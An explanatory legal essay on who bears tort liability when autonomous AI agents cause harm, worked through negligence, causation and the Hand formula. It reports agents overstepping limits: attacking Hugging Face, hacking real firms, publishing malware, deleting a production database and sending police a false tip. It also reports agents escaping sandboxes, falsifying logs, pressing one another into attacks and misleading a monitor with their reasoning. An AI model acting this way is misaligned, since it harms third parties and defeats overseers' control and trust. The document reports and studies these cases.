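# Who pays when an autonomous AI agent causes harm: dividing liability between developers, deployers and users

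## Who can be made to pay when an AI agent causes harm?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as running code, sending messages or spending money, with little human review of each step. A bill that US Senator Mark Warner introduced in 2026 uses a similar definition. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, the bill covers programs that plan, act and use tools to complete a task, rather than ones that only respond to a single prompt.

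A person seeking compensation for harm caused by an AI agent will usually have to bring a tort claim. A tort is a civil wrong for which a court can order compensation. In the United States, state judges developed most tort rules case by case (Congressional Research Service, *Introduction to Tort Law*, 2023). But Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that there are few precedents on who pays for the damage a rogue agent does.

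### One harmful act and the people around it

Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* describes a small case from Australia. A man asked his AI agent to get him a place in a full fitness class, and the agent allegedly broke into the booking software and took someone else's spot for him. Suppose the allegation is true, and that one company trained the model and another built the agent on top of it.

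The developer is the company that trained the underlying model. It chose the training data, the amount of training and the safeguards, which is why Herbosch (2025), in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, considers developers uniquely able to prevent or correct safety problems. Neither the second company nor the man told this agent to break into anything, so if the model acquired its readiness to do so in training, the harm originated there. Usually only the developer can remove such a tendency; others can at most restrict it. But the developer cannot know in advance that somebody will use its model on a gym's booking page. According to *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025), providers resist liability because they cannot quantify risks that depend on how other people use the system. The developer earns a fee from every customer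 and can spread the cost of safety over all of them through its prices.

The deployer is the business that builds the model into a service or puts the agent to work. It decides which tools the agent can reach and which steps need a human's approval. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that a deployer with the power to configure, constrain and terminate an agent probably controls it in the legal sense. The deployer seldom knows much about how the model was trained, but *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that enough incidents of agents exceeding their instructions have now been published that a deployer knows, or ought to know, that such harm can happen. The deployer gains from the agent by earning subscription revenue or by saving on wages.

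The user is the person or firm that gives the agent its task. Here he picked the goal, presumably handed over a login, and got his place in the class. He could hardly have checked the model for a tendency to hack, and he couldn't have fixed it if he had found one. But users aren't always so helpless. In Herbosch's counterexample, a doctor relies on an AI tool while fully aware of its error rate, so it makes little sense to hold only the developer accountable.

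The person who lost the booking is a third party, meaning someone harmed who had no contract with the developer, the deployer or the user. The gym is a less clear example because the user was presumably its customer. The third party had no control over the agent and gained nothing from its use. They may also never learn that an agent was involved, which Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief on agents and liability, lists among the obstacles to holding anyone accountable.

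Real chains are often more complicated. Axios includes cloud providers among the possible payers, and asks who should pay when a business builds its agent on an open-source model and runs that model on another company's servers. A single company can also fill every role in the chain. In October 2026, the AI developer Anthropic disclosed that one of its internal research agents had tried to fill in State Department visa applications and had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder (Kahn, 2026, *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*). Neither action had much effect. Anthropic had built the agent and was running it, so there was no outside deployer or customer to share the blame.

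### What the victim has to prove, and what the money is for

In an ordinary tort claim, the victim must prove that the defendant owed them a duty and breached it, and that the breach caused an injury the courts recognise. To prove causation, the victim must show that the injury would not have happened without the breach and that the connection between the two is direct enough. The second requirement typically limits liability to harm the defendant could reasonably have anticipated, a condition lawyers call foreseeability.

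In the case of the lost fitness class, the claimant would argue that the developer should have trained its model not to break into computer systems. The Congressional Research Service notes that courts have been less willing to entertain negligence claims over purely economic losses, such as this one, than over personal injury or property damage, so the claim may fail before anyone examines the model. If it survives, the claimant needs evidence of what a careful developer would have done differently, and the company holds most of that evidence. The claimant must also prove causation, and Herbosch points out that it is often unclear whether the harm would have occurred even with diligent practices. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, is less worried about developers holding the evidence. She told Axios that if an autonomous vehicle runs a red light, a court may reasonably infer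 fault from that alone, without access to the underlying data.

Tort law has two main aims. One is compensation: a defendant who carelessly does $3,000 of damage pays the owner $3,000. The other is deterrence. Herbosch describes the mechanism in terms of a company deciding whether to spend more on safety before it launches an agent. If the claims it expects to face cost less than the extra precautions, it may skip the precautions. (Punishment is a lesser aim, and courts keep punitive damages for egregious conduct.)

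Liability that compensates victims usually also deters harm, but not always. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) discusses no-fault funds, which would pay victims quickly without deciding who was to blame. Such a fund would compensate well but deter poorly unless companies' contributions depended on how much harm they caused. When a defendant is what lawyers call judgment-proof, with too little money or insurance to pay, liability fails both to compensate and to deter.

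### Why nobody can sue the agent

A court will not hold the agent that did the hacking liable, because tort law treats AI systems as objects incapable of legal responsibility (*How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, 2025). An agent owes no duties, so it cannot breach one, and it has no money to pay damages.

Air Canada's customer-service chatbot wrongly told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. When Moffatt sued, the airline argued that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) calls the airline's argument predictable and warns against encouraging it, because the more independence courts attribute to software, the more companies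 will try to limit their liability for what it does.

Since 1 January 2026, according to Srinivasan (2026), California's AB 316 has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law keeps the blame among people and companies but doesn't determine which of them is responsible.

Some legal scholars want to give agents a legal status. LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* proposes making them "legal actors", with duties and possibly no rights, so that courts could call an agent's action illegal in the ordinary sense. That status alone would not compensate anyone who was harmed, because an agent that cannot own property cannot pay a judgment.

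### The forms of liability

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. A driver who hits a pedestrian is negligent if they were looking at a phone, but not if they took every reasonable precaution.

Under strict liability, defendants are liable for harm they cause, however careful they were. Kahn gives the example of a tiger's owner, who in many jurisdictions is responsible for any injuries the animal causes.

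Under product liability, makers and sellers are liable for harm caused by a defective product. The claimant has to prove the defect, but generally doesn't have to prove that the seller was careless.

Vicarious liability is liability for someone else's wrong. An employer typically pays when an employee carelessly causes a crash while driving on company business, but typically doesn't when the employee was acting outside the job.

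Of these grounds for liability, only ordinary negligence clearly applies to developers under existing American law, according to Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*. No state court has clearly settled whether software is a product or a service. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful.

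### Contract, fines and criminal law

Tort is one of several ways to make a company pay for harm, and contract is the most familiar of the others. The developer, deployer and user can, and often should, agree on who covers which losses. But their agreement cannot bind the person who lost the fitness class, because that person never signed it. Tort duties don't depend on a promise, and tort actions most often arise between strangers, according to CALI's textbook *A 21st-Century Overview of Tort Law*.

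In the nineteenth century, a person injured by a product could get tort relief only if they had a contract with its seller. The American case *MacPherson v. Buick* overturned that rule early in the twentieth century, according to a Lawfare essay on the history of product liability. Without that change, most third parties harmed by a defective product would have nobody to sue.

Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators can fine a company that fails to disclose certain AI interactions, even if nobody was hurt. The fine may deter companies, but the money does not go to any victim.

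In criminal law, the government brings the case, must prove it beyond reasonable doubt, and often has to show intent. A tort claimant only needs to show that their account is more likely than not to be true. The main US hacking law requires the government to prove intent, and *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes how difficult that is when an agent acted by itself. The man in Australia wanted a fitness class, and if he never meant his agent to hack anything, a prosecutor would struggle to prove intent on his part too.

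### Why agents are harder than chatbots

A chatbot's words usually do harm only after a person reads them and acts on them. Even so, a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries in June 2026 and rejected the defence that users can check for themselves, according to *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026). That defence is often unavailable when an agent causes harm, because the agent can act before anyone has a chance to check its output.

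In an early case from February 2025, OpenAI's agent Operator spent $31.43 of the journalist Geoffrey Fowler's money on eggs. Fowler had logged it into his grocery account but had never authorised a purchase, and OpenAI had built in safeguards meant to prevent such irreversible steps. Haykel argues from such cases that American law has been lenient towards software partly because software was a passive tool whose direct harms were hard to identify, and that this reasoning applies poorly to agents.

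Without human review, it is also harder to find the mistake. An agent may make hundreds of decisions after a single prompt (*The AI Criminal Mastermind*, 2026), and *Operational Agency* (2026) describes commercial tools in which one instruction creates teams of sub-agents that act without the user's confirmation. Jordi Weinstock of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told Farrar (*Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, 2026) that if a task were spread over thousands of agents, no human could easily reconstruct the chain of decisions afterwards.

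*Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) argues that tort law, as it applies to AI, relies on the user's control over the output and the developer's ability to foresee the uses and harms. If either is strong, courts can generally find someone to hold responsible. For example, when a user asks a chatbot to draft a contract and signs it with the errors still in it, the user is probably responsible. Agents can weaken both control and foreseeability at the same time. *Acting with AI* (2026) describes the resulting case as one where the user did not fully choose the harmful path and the developer did not specifically foresee it.

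The victim is also more likely to be a stranger. Moffatt was Air Canada's customer, and Fowler was Operator's user. But the Philadelphia police had not asked Anthropic for anything, and the AI platform Hugging Face had not agreed to deal with the OpenAI agents that hacked into it in July 2026. Such victims had no terms of service to read and no chance to refuse the risk.

### A loss that nobody intended

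If no defendant is liable, the loss stays with the victim, who usually had the least control over what happened.

The Trump administration wants developers to pay, and thinks existing law can make them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the surest way to achieve safety is to make creators "liable for what they build and generate", as Stanciuc reports. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, doubts that current law makes developers pay. He warned in the same article that an agent might do something that would be a crime if a person did it, "and yet no one could be liable". Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, also sees essential gaps in liability, especially for model developers.

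Herbosch is more optimistic about existing doctrine, which he thinks needs adjusting more than replacing. He would put most of the burden on developers, because they can usually prevent the harm at the lowest cost, and would hold users responsible where they understood the risk. In some cases, he also sees a strong argument for society bearing part of the loss, since early agents may bring public benefits that neither their makers nor their users can capture. That argument is easier to accept if a public fund covers the loss than if it falls on the people the agent happens to harm.

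Two proposals in Congress differ on whether careful developers should be liable. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would hold developers responsible even if they had taken reasonable care. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, says the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. A reckless developer could lose under either proposal. The choice is harder when a developer took every reasonable precaution and its agent still broke into the booking system, because either the developer pays despite its care or a stranger who did nothing bears the loss.

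## Where does an agent's harmful act come from?

Whether a careful developer should pay for the lost fitness class depends partly on why the agent broke in. An agent's harmful acts have four main sources:

- Training may give the model a tendency that nobody wanted, such as a readiness to cheat when a task is hard.
- The developer's own testing may bring a model into contact with outsiders before its release. Developers often turn off the normal safeguards in these tests, because they want to know the most a model can do.
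- The deployer's permissions and safeguards determine what the agent can reach and which steps need a human's approval.
- The user's instruction may ask for something harmful, or leave out a limit that turns out to matter.

Anthropic's alignment researchers make a simpler distinction between a model that follows a harmful request and a model that pursues motives of its own. Researchers can tell the two apart in a simulation because they write the request themselves. But in most of the incidents that came to light in 2026, a tendency in the model caused harm only because someone had also given the agent too much access or too little supervision.

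### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models, including one it never meant to release, could hack. In its test, ExploitGym, an agent has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. But three investigators from the research groups METR and Redwood Research found that about 1,200 of the agents had set up a shared message board, and that about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

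The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, reached some internal data and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also broke into a third party's application on the cloud platform Modal and into OpenAI's research systems.

OpenAI was the developer, deployer and user. It trained the models, set the task, ran the test and chose the safeguards. Other parties also had some control. The agents got out through an unknown flaw in another company's software, and they got into Hugging Face by combining flaws in its systems with login details left exposed on the internet.

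OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces part of the cause to reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. In one training run that contributed to the main model, elaborate cheating became more common and the training then reinforced it. Unauthorised messages between agents also became more common during a training run. OpenAI says only that the reinforced cheating "may have contributed" to what the model did later.

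The test itself made things worse. It included 198 tasks, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever answered correctly, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack. The agents rarely gave up, even on hopeless tasks. Many already had their hidden code but thought the automated grader would also check how they had obtained it. They attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how to fool that check. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't include the check, so the attack didn't improve their scores.

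OpenAI had also left out the protections that its customers get. In a test it built afterwards, running the models with ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software could reduce their tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. OpenAI's monitoring system was not running on ExploitGym either. OpenAI estimates that the current version of that system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

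OpenAI had earlier warnings. An internal team noticed the messaging and some forbidden internet access in late May. According to OpenAI's technical report, a security tool raised an alert on 27 June, staff traced the activity to ExploitGym, and the staff on call advised that the test did not have to stop. After the agents caused an outage, OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. The attack on Hugging Face's servers began four days later.

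OpenAI had told the agents to hack something, but nobody told them to attack Hugging Face. One agent wrote that the attack was "potentially outside intended scope" and took part anyway. Its willingness to do so probably came from training. But by OpenAI's own figures, the same models would have been far less dangerous in their normal surroundings, so the harm did not come from training alone.

### Anthropic changes its explanation

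OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which Anthropic published on 30 July, reports that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. One was a real company that happened to share its name with the fictional target of an exercise, and Claude reached a database holding several hundred rows of its data. In another exercise, Claude published a malicious software package on a public registry. Fifteen real systems installed it, including one belonging to a security company, whose credentials Claude then used. The third organisation lost control of an online application after Claude failed to reach its intended target and looked for others.

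Two companies each controlled part of the test setup. Irregular, an outside firm, had built the test environments, and Anthropic had written the instructions, in which it told Claude that internet access was unavailable. Claude did have access, because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. The instructions also set no limits on where Claude could search.

Anthropic first thought the incidents were more an operational failure than a fault in the models, since Claude had apparently mistaken real companies for part of a simulation. It withdrew that view in September, after finding a fourth incident. Its researchers had restarted the models from points in the original runs and changed the evidence they saw. Stronger hints that the targets were real made little difference to Claude Mythos 5, the model that published the malicious package, and only unambiguous evidence stopped it. Claude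 Opus 4.7, which had attacked the company with the unlucky name, responded much better, and went ahead significantly less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

So clearer instructions might have protected one victim but not another. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to recklessness and to biased reasoning, meaning that the models interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them carry on. It still believes that the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been cut off from the internet as planned. Both explanations can be true, but they point to different defendants. A lawyer relying on the July account would look mainly at how Anthropic and Irregular had set up the tests, while one relying on the September account would also examine how Anthropic trained its models.

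Meta has also said its models hacked real-world systems in pre-release testing, Axios reports. That makes testing one source of the harm, but doesn't show how much the models' training contributed or who else was involved in the set-up.

Sometimes the tester is an outsider. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, documented 19 actions against real people and organisations during its own hacking tests, including creating fake identities and sending deceptive emails. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Mythos 5 had internet access by design, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), so nobody had misconfigured the tests.

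### A false tip, a deleted database and a fitness class

The false murder tip that Philadelphia police received also came from a test, though a much more ordinary one. Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, to make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page concerned an unsolved homicide and had a form for tips. Claude wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the scene, although the page did not describe a perpetrator. The instructions had forbidden logging in, buying things, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive. But according to Anthropic's report, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), they "did not rule out form submissions".

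The department's system flagged the tip as spam, so no detective acted on it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists the tip alongside cases in which Claude exploited a software flaw or worked around a restriction on access to data. Either a better instruction from Anthropic or a model that didn't invent eyewitness evidence would have prevented the tip. Anthropic presumably didn't foresee that a random page would be about a murder, but it chose to run the agent on random pages.

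In late April 2026, a Cursor coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. According to *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026), the agent ran into a problem with its credentials while working on a test version of the software. It found another credential in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume in about nine seconds. The volume held both the live database and its backups.

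This time four companies had some control. Anthropic trained the model, and Cursor supplied the agent. PocketOS wrote explicit safety rules, which the agent broke, but it also left a powerful credential where the agent could find it. The cloud provider's platform carried out the deletion without asking anyone to confirm. PocketOS was the direct victim, and its customers presumably suffered too. Brinsa puts most weight on access, because it usually determines how much damage is possible. That is a good reason to limit an agent's credentials, but it doesn't explain why the agent ignored its rules. The exposed credential made the deletion easier, but it wasn't the only cause.

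Much less is known about the fitness class in Australia, where even the hacking is only alleged. If the user typed "get me in, whatever it takes", he bears some of the blame. If he made an ordinary request and the deployer had put no limits on the agent, more of the blame may lie with the deployer. If the deployer had clearly prohibited this kind of action and the agent did it anyway, the most likely cause is the model's training. A court cannot tell from the lost booking which version is true, because all three lead to it.

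### What happens when only the model changes

After its own incidents, Anthropic put eight of its Claude models through the same simulations, and their conduct varied widely, as we would expect if training matters. Knowing which company made a model therefore isn't enough to predict how it will behave.

In one simulation, the only solution to a hacking exercise lay outside the permitted targets. In another, agents doing ordinary software and data work could finish only by getting past the boundary of their sandbox, the sealed environment they ran in.

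| Claude model | Runs with a severely harmful act in the hacking exercise | Runs with an attempt to leave the sandbox |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Opus 4.6, the model in the PocketOS incident, tried to leave its sandbox in more than half of the runs, while Mythos 5.1 never did. But Mythos 5.1 did worse than Opus 4.6 in the hacking exercise, so neither can simply be called the safer model. Anthropic warns that the rates are probably inflated because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour. In the hacking exercise, every model that did something harmful had correctly concluded that at least part of the situation was fake.

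Finished models differ in size and design as well as in training, so researchers have to train two copies of the same model differently to isolate the effect of training. Anthropic has done this at least twice.

In the first experiment, Anthropic trained a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 to be more willing to cheat. It then placed the variant in a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, with a task that no agent could complete honestly. The variant attacked the simulated Hugging Face in 38% of runs. Eight ordinary Claude models, including the normal Opus 4.8, never did. This shows that training a model to cheat can lead it to attack a third party. It doesn't show that accidental rewards for cheating had the same effect at OpenAI, though OpenAI's description of its training is consistent with that.

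The other experiment started from a copy of Mythos 5 midway through its training. Anthropic gave this copy more exercises in respecting limits. In a typical exercise, the task is impossible for a legitimate reason, and the model earns a reward only for accepting failure. In a small test, another AI model then scored how badly each version twisted evidence to suit itself, on a scale where 10 is worst. The copy averaged about 5.2 before the extra exercises and about 2.8 after them, while the final Mythos 5 averaged about 4.1.

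Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic trained one version with a few early exercises of this sort and one without. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but by no more than the usual variation between runs, and employees found it much more usable. Anthropic chose that version. It now calls removing the exercises a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusually bad behaviour. This is the clearest known example of a specific training decision that may have led to harm, although Anthropic looked for a single root cause of the biased reasoning and couldn't find one.

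Training can also remove a bad tendency. In earlier tests, Claude models sometimes resorted to blackmail, which Anthropic blamed on internet text that portrays AI as evil and self-preserving. According to heise online's *Anthropic finds answer*, the company changed its training, and every model from Claude Haiku 4.5 onwards has had a perfect score on that test. But Haiku 4.5 also sent the false murder tip, so a developer can evidently fix a tendency it knows about and still release a model with another one.

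### What happens when only the surroundings change

An agent's conduct also depends on its surroundings. OpenAI achieved the hundredfold drop it measured by changing only the instructions and software around its models. Those surroundings include other agents, and in the Hugging Face attack, agents drew one another into taking part. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments on the message board. Wijk and colleagues sampled the records of 30 agents at random and found that nine had at some point received work that traced back to that agent. Some agents recruited others and pressed them to run experiments that risked ruining their own tasks.

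Wijk and colleagues also counted 533 agents active on the message board at the height of the attack. More than 90% of them quickly joined in, even though they realised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. OpenAI describes one agent that stopped because it lacked authorisation to run code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation. A few agents read the same board and refused to take part. The attack was not a controlled experiment, so we can't tell how many of those that joined in would have attacked Hugging Face on their own.

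These results help a developer that wants to blame the deployer, since the deployer usually decides how many agents work together and whether anyone supervises them. But they don't clear the developer, because a readiness to follow other agents into an attack is a tendency of the model. OpenAI is now building training exercises that teach its models to distrust unauthorised instructions. If those exercises work, a deployer could run the same group of agents with less risk.

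### Tracing the cause afterwards

To decide whose conduct mattered, a court has to ask what would have happened if one party had acted differently. It could start with the logs, which record what people told the agent, what access it had and what it did. In the PocketOS case, good logs would show the written rules, the stray credential and the missing request for confirmation. Brinsa thinks companies will need something like a chain of custody for their agents' instructions and permissions, and that a company that can produce one will be much better placed than one that can only say it was surprised.

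Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, expects audit logs to settle most of these arguments. According to Brinsa, he said in September 2026 that when AI companies had claimed a system escaped human control, the logs later showed that it had followed its instructions. This is hard to reconcile with the year's best-documented cases. The PocketOS agent broke its written rules, and nobody at OpenAI asked for an attack on Hugging Face.

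Logs can also be wrong. The OpenAI agents worked on ways to falsify the record of their own actions to fool their grader. Wijk and colleagues found successful falsifications, all small, in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated.

The reasoning a model writes as it works is even less reliable evidence of why it acted. Anthropic's first, mistaken account of its incidents relied on what Claude had written about being in a simulation. Written reasoning also misled one of Anthropic's automated monitors, which flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50% when researchers showed it only the instructions, actions and results. The same text might mislead a judge or jury just as easily.

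Rerunning an incident with other models bears more directly on the legal question of whether the harm would have happened anyway. Anthropic restarted the malicious-package run from just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, and let several models choose the next step. Mythos 5 held back about 23% of the time, while Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 held back every time. A claimant could use this to argue that a better-trained model would not have harmed the victims. The defendant would reply that Anthropic tested only one step, and that the other models were continuing from actions they hadn't taken themselves.

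A single run can misrepresent how a model usually behaves. In the third of the July incidents, Claude stopped attacking when it realised the company was real, and Anthropic initially presented this as an encouraging sign. When its researchers reran that moment, the same model stopped only about 5.5% of the time.

The developer holds most of this evidence. Deployers and the makers of agent software may have their own logs, but only the developer has the training records and can rerun an unreleased model. Victims may have no evidence. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations in its July disclosure, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Philadelphia police heard about the false tip of 18 July on 7 October, nine days after Anthropic discovered it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The METR and Redwood investigators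 got more than a thousand unredacted transcripts from OpenAI, but OpenAI had chosen to give them access and could redact what they published. An ordinary claimant would need a court order, or a rule that eases the burden of proof when the defendant holds the evidence.

The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the root causes of the most serious ones. Senator Warner's bill would require agents to keep auditable records in real time. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill doesn't specify who bears the loss when an agent acts without authorisation, and advises companies to cover logging, incident notification and liability in their contracts with suppliers. The bill is mainly about agents that shop and manage accounts for consumers, so it would not obviously apply to developers' internal tests, where OpenAI's and Anthropic's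 agents did their damage. The records it requires could prove that an agent broke its rules, but a victim would still need the developer's training records to find out why.

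## What does negligence law ask of each party?

A victim can sue the developer, the deployer or the user for negligence, but must prove that each defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused an injury of a kind the courts compensate. What counts as reasonable care differs between the parties because each controls a different part of what an agent does.

### How much care is reasonable?

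Nobody has to take every possible precaution. To decide which ones a careful person would take, American courts sometimes use the Hand formula. Judge Learned Hand set it out in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor. A defendant who skips a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

B is the burden of taking the precaution, P is the probability of the loss, and L is the size of the loss. Few precautions remove a risk completely, so P is better defined as how much the precaution would reduce that probability.

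Suppose a food wholesaler uses an AI agent to book delivery slots at warehouses. Each year there is a 1% chance that the agent, unable to get a slot honestly, breaks into the software of a warehouse that has no contract with the wholesaler and accidentally shuts down the refrigeration. That would spoil $2 million of other people's food. The expected loss is 1% of $2 million, or $20,000 a year. The company that trained the model, the company that sells the booking agent and the wholesaler could each do something about it:

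| Precaution | Who can take it | Yearly cost | Drop in probability | Expected loss prevented | Required? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training fix | Developer | $3,000 | 0.6 points | $12,000 | Yes |
| Limits on the agent's permissions | Deployer | $2,000 | 0.3 points | $6,000 | Yes |
| Manual check of the agent's work | User | $5,000 | 0.05 points | $1,000 | No |

If the developer and the deployer both do what the formula requires, they spend $5,000 between them and the probability falls to 0.1%. That leaves an expected loss of $2,000, so the total cost is $7,000 a year, compared with $20,000 if nobody does anything. Adding the user's check would raise the total to $11,000.

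The remaining $2,000 falls on the owners of the food. If the agent breaks in despite the training fix and the permission limits, nobody was negligent and the owners get nothing. (Whether the developer should pay anyway is the main question about strict liability.)

Nobody could estimate these numbers precisely for a real agent. A training fix protects everyone who uses the model, so the $3,000 has to be this one deployment's share of the cost. If the fix costs $3 million and 1,000 similar deployments run on the model, it prevents $12 million of expected losses and is clearly worth making. A court could easily compare the full $3 million with only the $12,000 benefit to this one warehouse, and would then wrongly excuse the developer.

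The example also assumes that the effects of the precautions simply add up. In practice, strict permission limits might stop many of the same break-ins as the training fix, so each would be less valuable once the other was in place.

### The developer

American courts define the duty of care broadly, as an obligation not to create unreasonable risks to others, so defendants seldom contest it. But Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, expects that some courts might excuse a developer if its model injures a distant victim whom the developer could not have foreseen at release.

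English law may be narrower. On 7 July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT) published a legal statement on liability for AI harms, which six barristers and other lawyers wrote, as Fountain Court's *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026) reports. The Ministry of Justice supports the taskforce, and the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos chairs it. Its statement covers the private law of England and Wales and does not bind any court. But courts have widely cited its earlier statements on cryptoassets and digital securities, according to Whittaker, in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*

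The taskforce thinks a developer of a foundation model (a general-purpose model that other companies build on) is unlikely to owe a duty for harm from unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* adds that a company further down the supply chain is more likely to have taken on a duty if it has previously issued updates to address risks of harm. This is slightly perverse, because a company that never issued such updates would have a better argument that it owed no duty.

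If a developer owes a duty of care, the court compares its conduct with that of a reasonable developer. Choi explains that the standard is objective. A hobbyist and a paid expert both have to know what a reasonably prudent AI modeller would know, and ignorance of a commonly used technique is no excuse. But a developer doesn't have to adopt cutting-edge research that few people use yet.

Anthropic's decision to drop some early exercises in respecting limits from the training of Mythos 5 is a hard case under this standard. Anthropic now calls the decision a mistake, but its tests at the time showed no clear harm to alignment, and employees preferred the model trained without the exercises. Under the Hand formula, keeping the exercises seemed to reduce the probability of harm by close to zero, and the burden of keeping them included a less useful product. Negligence depends on what a reasonable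 developer would have known at the time of the decision, so Anthropic's later regret doesn't prove a breach. A claimant would probably do better to argue that a careful developer would have run more tests before choosing.

The claim against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack looks much easier to make. OpenAI had at least two warnings before it restarted its hacking tests without its monitoring system. A claimant could argue that this was careless without having to explain to a jury how reinforcement learning works.

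A negligence claim requires an injury to the claimant as well as carelessness by the defendant. As Choi notes, a driver who runs a red light and hits nobody may get a ticket, but nobody can sue them for negligence. Philadelphia's police system flagged Claude's false murder tip as spam, so the police would struggle to show an injury, however careless Anthropic had been.

Recovery also depends on the type of injury. Courts routinely compensate property damage, such as spoiled food, but most American courts reject negligence claims for purely economic losses, such as a stolen delivery slot or the lost fitness class. A minority allow claims for economic losses that they can limit in some identifiable way. Choi describes data breaches as a notable exception to the usual rule, which might help a victim like Hugging Face. In England, a claimant with a purely economic loss generally needs a "special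 relationship" with the defendant, according to Bristows' *Can AI be sued?*, which discusses the taskforce's draft. A stranger whose systems an agent breaks into would rarely have one.

### The deployer

The deployer's main precaution is to limit what the agent can access. In the warehouse example, these limits prevent harm worth three times their cost. They are even more justified when the deployer knows that the agent holds a powerful credential or will run unmonitored.

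A deployer that retrains the model takes on more of the responsibility. If the retrained model behaves very differently from the original, Choi thinks the developer has a stronger argument that it could not have foreseen the harm.

Causation can be hard to prove against a deployer. Suppose the developer skipped the training fix, the deployer skipped the permission limits, and the agent spoiled the food. Without either precaution, the probability of spoilage was 1%. Permission limits would have cut it to 0.7%, preventing only three in ten such accidents. In an ordinary claim, the owners of the food have to show that the deployer's precaution would more likely than not have saved it. They can't, so the deployer pays nothing, even though the precaution was cheap and the law clearly required it. The claim against the developer succeeds because the training fix would have prevented six in ten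 accidents.

If the developer had made its fix, the permission limits would have cut the probability of an accident from 0.4% to 0.1%. The limits would then have prevented three in four accidents, and the deployer would be liable. The careless deployer therefore avoids liability only because the developer was also careless.

Herbosch suggests a remedy from medical malpractice. When a doctor fails to give a treatment that works only some of the time, nobody can tell whether it would have worked for that patient. In such cases, courts have held that the doctor deprived the patient of a chance of recovery, and have awarded the whole loss multiplied by the probability that the doctor caused it. Under this rule, the developer would pay 60% of the $2 million loss from the spoiled food, or $1.2 million, and the deployer 30%, or $600,000. The owners would bear the remaining $200,000.

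The rule also gives each company the right incentive. A deployer that skips the permission limits faces a 1% chance each year of paying $600,000, which is an expected cost of $6,000. That is exactly the loss the limits would have prevented, so skipping them to save $2,000 is a bad bargain whatever the developer does. (The same calculation works for the developer's $12,000.)

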